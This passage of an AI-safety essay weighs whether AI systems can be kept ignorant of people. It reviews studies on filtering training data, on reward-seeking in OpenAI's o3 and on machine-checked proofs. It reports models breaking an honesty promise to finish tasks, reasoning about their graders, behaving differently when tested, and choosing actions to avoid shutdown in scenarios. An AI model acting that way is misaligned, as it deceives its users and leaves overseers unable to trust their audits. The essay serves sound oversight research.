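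Shah's strongest reply was that a vastly more capable system that wanted resources would have a reason to study the outside world, where it would find people and could learn about them very quickly. He largely accepted that a STEM AI only somewhat smarter than people would be less dangerous, because it wouldn't know enough to deceive them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever. He had in mind using it for a few technical steps, such as learning to scan brains well enough to run simulated people, who could then take on the questions that do involve human values.

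An audience member pointed out that an AI that understood agents in general might be able to attack its operators without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found this worrying too, though less so, and did not know whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. If it can't, no very powerful system can meet the defender's condition of never reasoning about powerful optimisers.

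At the end, Shah still thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. But he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering before sales and marketing, a step that needs no new theory.

### Removing a subject from the training text

Neither of them had experiments to cite. Researchers have since tested the more modest idea of removing one subject from a language model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

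They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To find the text to remove, they had another language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage, and they removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

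To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used questions about related but harmless biology. The original test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers got 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model doesn't see the options together. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

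The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject later, when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could still reason well with the facts in the passage.

Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove. The word list worked because dangerous biology has its own vocabulary and fills a small part of the training text. Most text mentions people, and even text that doesn't carries traces of its author. A mathematical proof, for example, skips the steps its author thought obvious. A language model learns by predicting what a writer will put next, so predicting people is part of its basic task.

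O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. Skill at anticipating people seems closer to a general tendency, since a model could learn it from almost any part of its training data. The experiment with the passage also suggests that filtering may not keep a system ignorant of people if it talks to them, because every message gives it new information about them.

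Text about AI is easier to isolate, and removing it might help with another of the defender's conditions, that a system never wonder what kind of agent built it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered such text out of the training data of models of the same size, using word lists that flagged 9.30% of the main data. They also tried adding invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved well or badly. They gave each model thousands of short scenarios, in two sets, and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one that would bring an AI some advantage, such as avoiding being switched off. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any further training.

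| Training text | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AIs helped far more than removing text did. The difference persisted after all the models received the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text.

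These results give developers a reason to tell a model more about AI instead of keeping it ignorant. They don't count directly against Kumar and Garrabrant, because Tice and colleagues kept the text about people and measured what the models chose in written scenarios rather than what they knew about their testers.

### Training that draws attention to the grader

Clean data would not be enough if later training taught the system about its evaluators. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that this can happen. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers wanted or what it thought would score well. Both usually lead to the same behaviour,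 so watching the model is not enough to tell which it is doing.

They therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, according to which the grader (the automated process that scores the model's output) rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If *R* is how often a copy does some action *a*, the model's sensitivity to the grader is

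*R*(grader wants *a*, developer doesn't) − *R*(developer wants *a*, grader doesn't)

The documents have to contrast the two, because in early trials where they described only one party's wishes, the models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

In the test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in the run broke it 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points.

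The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that honesty would score well changed its behaviour. If it recognised that an inspector was testing its honesty, it might therefore behave much more honestly with the inspector than with its users.

The size of this trend varied between tasks, and the documents may have affected the model in unintended ways. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, perhaps because all the documents mentioned honesty so often. But sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Sensitivity to other parties changed little. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

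This counts against the idea that judging an AI only by its results keeps it from modelling people. The graders were automated, so much of what the model learned may have been about scoring programs rather than human psychology, but the audit loses its independence in either case. People write such programs to stand in for their own judgement, and Kumar and Garrabrant used "human model" to mean a model of the judging procedure.

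Some of the reasoning is plainly about people. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how others will test or score it. According to the account on OpenAI's alignment site, metagaming had become so elaborate in some scenarios by the end of the run that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned in several layers about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted.

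A critical essay, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions how much the published transcripts show. It also quotes the researchers' caveats that such reasoning is not harmful in itself and that successful cheating stayed rare over the part of training they examined. These caveats matter, but a model that avoids cheating in training can still make an audit unreliable.

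All these models had learned from human text before the reinforcement learning began, so they already had concepts of tests, companies and supervisors. Training may only have made those concepts more useful. The experiments therefore can't show whether a system that started without knowledge of people would come to model its graders. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable trained model to form concepts of its user, grader and developer, because these shape its situation so much. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since information about who wrote the program could not have raised its score.

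### Proofs that a machine can check

A test avoids the problem if knowing about the examiner doesn't help to pass it. Machine-checked proof is the best working example. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however reasonable it would look to a mathematician.

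In the transit system example, passing inspection became weak evidence once the system had learned what inspectors like. The kernel has no preferences, so a prover that understood human psychology perfectly would be no better at getting a false theorem past it. The proof might be long and persuasive, but people don't have to read it and can look at just the verdict, which is a single bit.

The kernel could still contain a bug, and a capable prover under optimization pressure might find it. Using several checkers written by different people would reduce this risk, since a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them. Securing a kernel is easier than making a human judge hard to fool, because a kernel is short enough for people to examine line by line and always gives the same result for the same proof.

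People still have to choose the theorem, because most true statements interest no one. A prover could produce them forever by adding larger and larger numbers. How much one could achieve with statements that are both useful and checkable depends partly on the world. Garrabrant illustrated this with hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. He imagined a world with different physics, where reversing one particular hash gave access to unlimited computing power. An AI there that knew only computer science could change everything with one answer that anyone could check. Our world has no known shortcut of this kind, but he thought the example showed that nothing about intelligence itself rules out the approach.

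People also write the definitions, and the kernel can't check whether they mean what their author intended. In Lean's main mathematical library, dividing a number by zero gives zero. This is convenient, but someone who doesn't know the convention could misread a theorem that involves division. Or suppose a programmer wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and defines this to mean that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that definition, so the programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

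The same difficulty is worse when the theorem is about a room. A designer might ask for a proof that a robot will never damage anything. The proof would have to be about a formal model of the room, and would cover only what the designer had put in that model. If the designer forgot the cable under the carpet, the kernel would accept a proof that the robot's route over it is harmless. The kernel checks the proof without human approval, but the designer still has to choose *f*.

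Most current AI provers start out as language models, so they have learned a great deal from human text about how people think. This knowledge can't help a prover get a false proof accepted by the kernel, but the prover can still use it in the explanation it writes to accompany the proof, or when suggesting which theorem people should ask for next.
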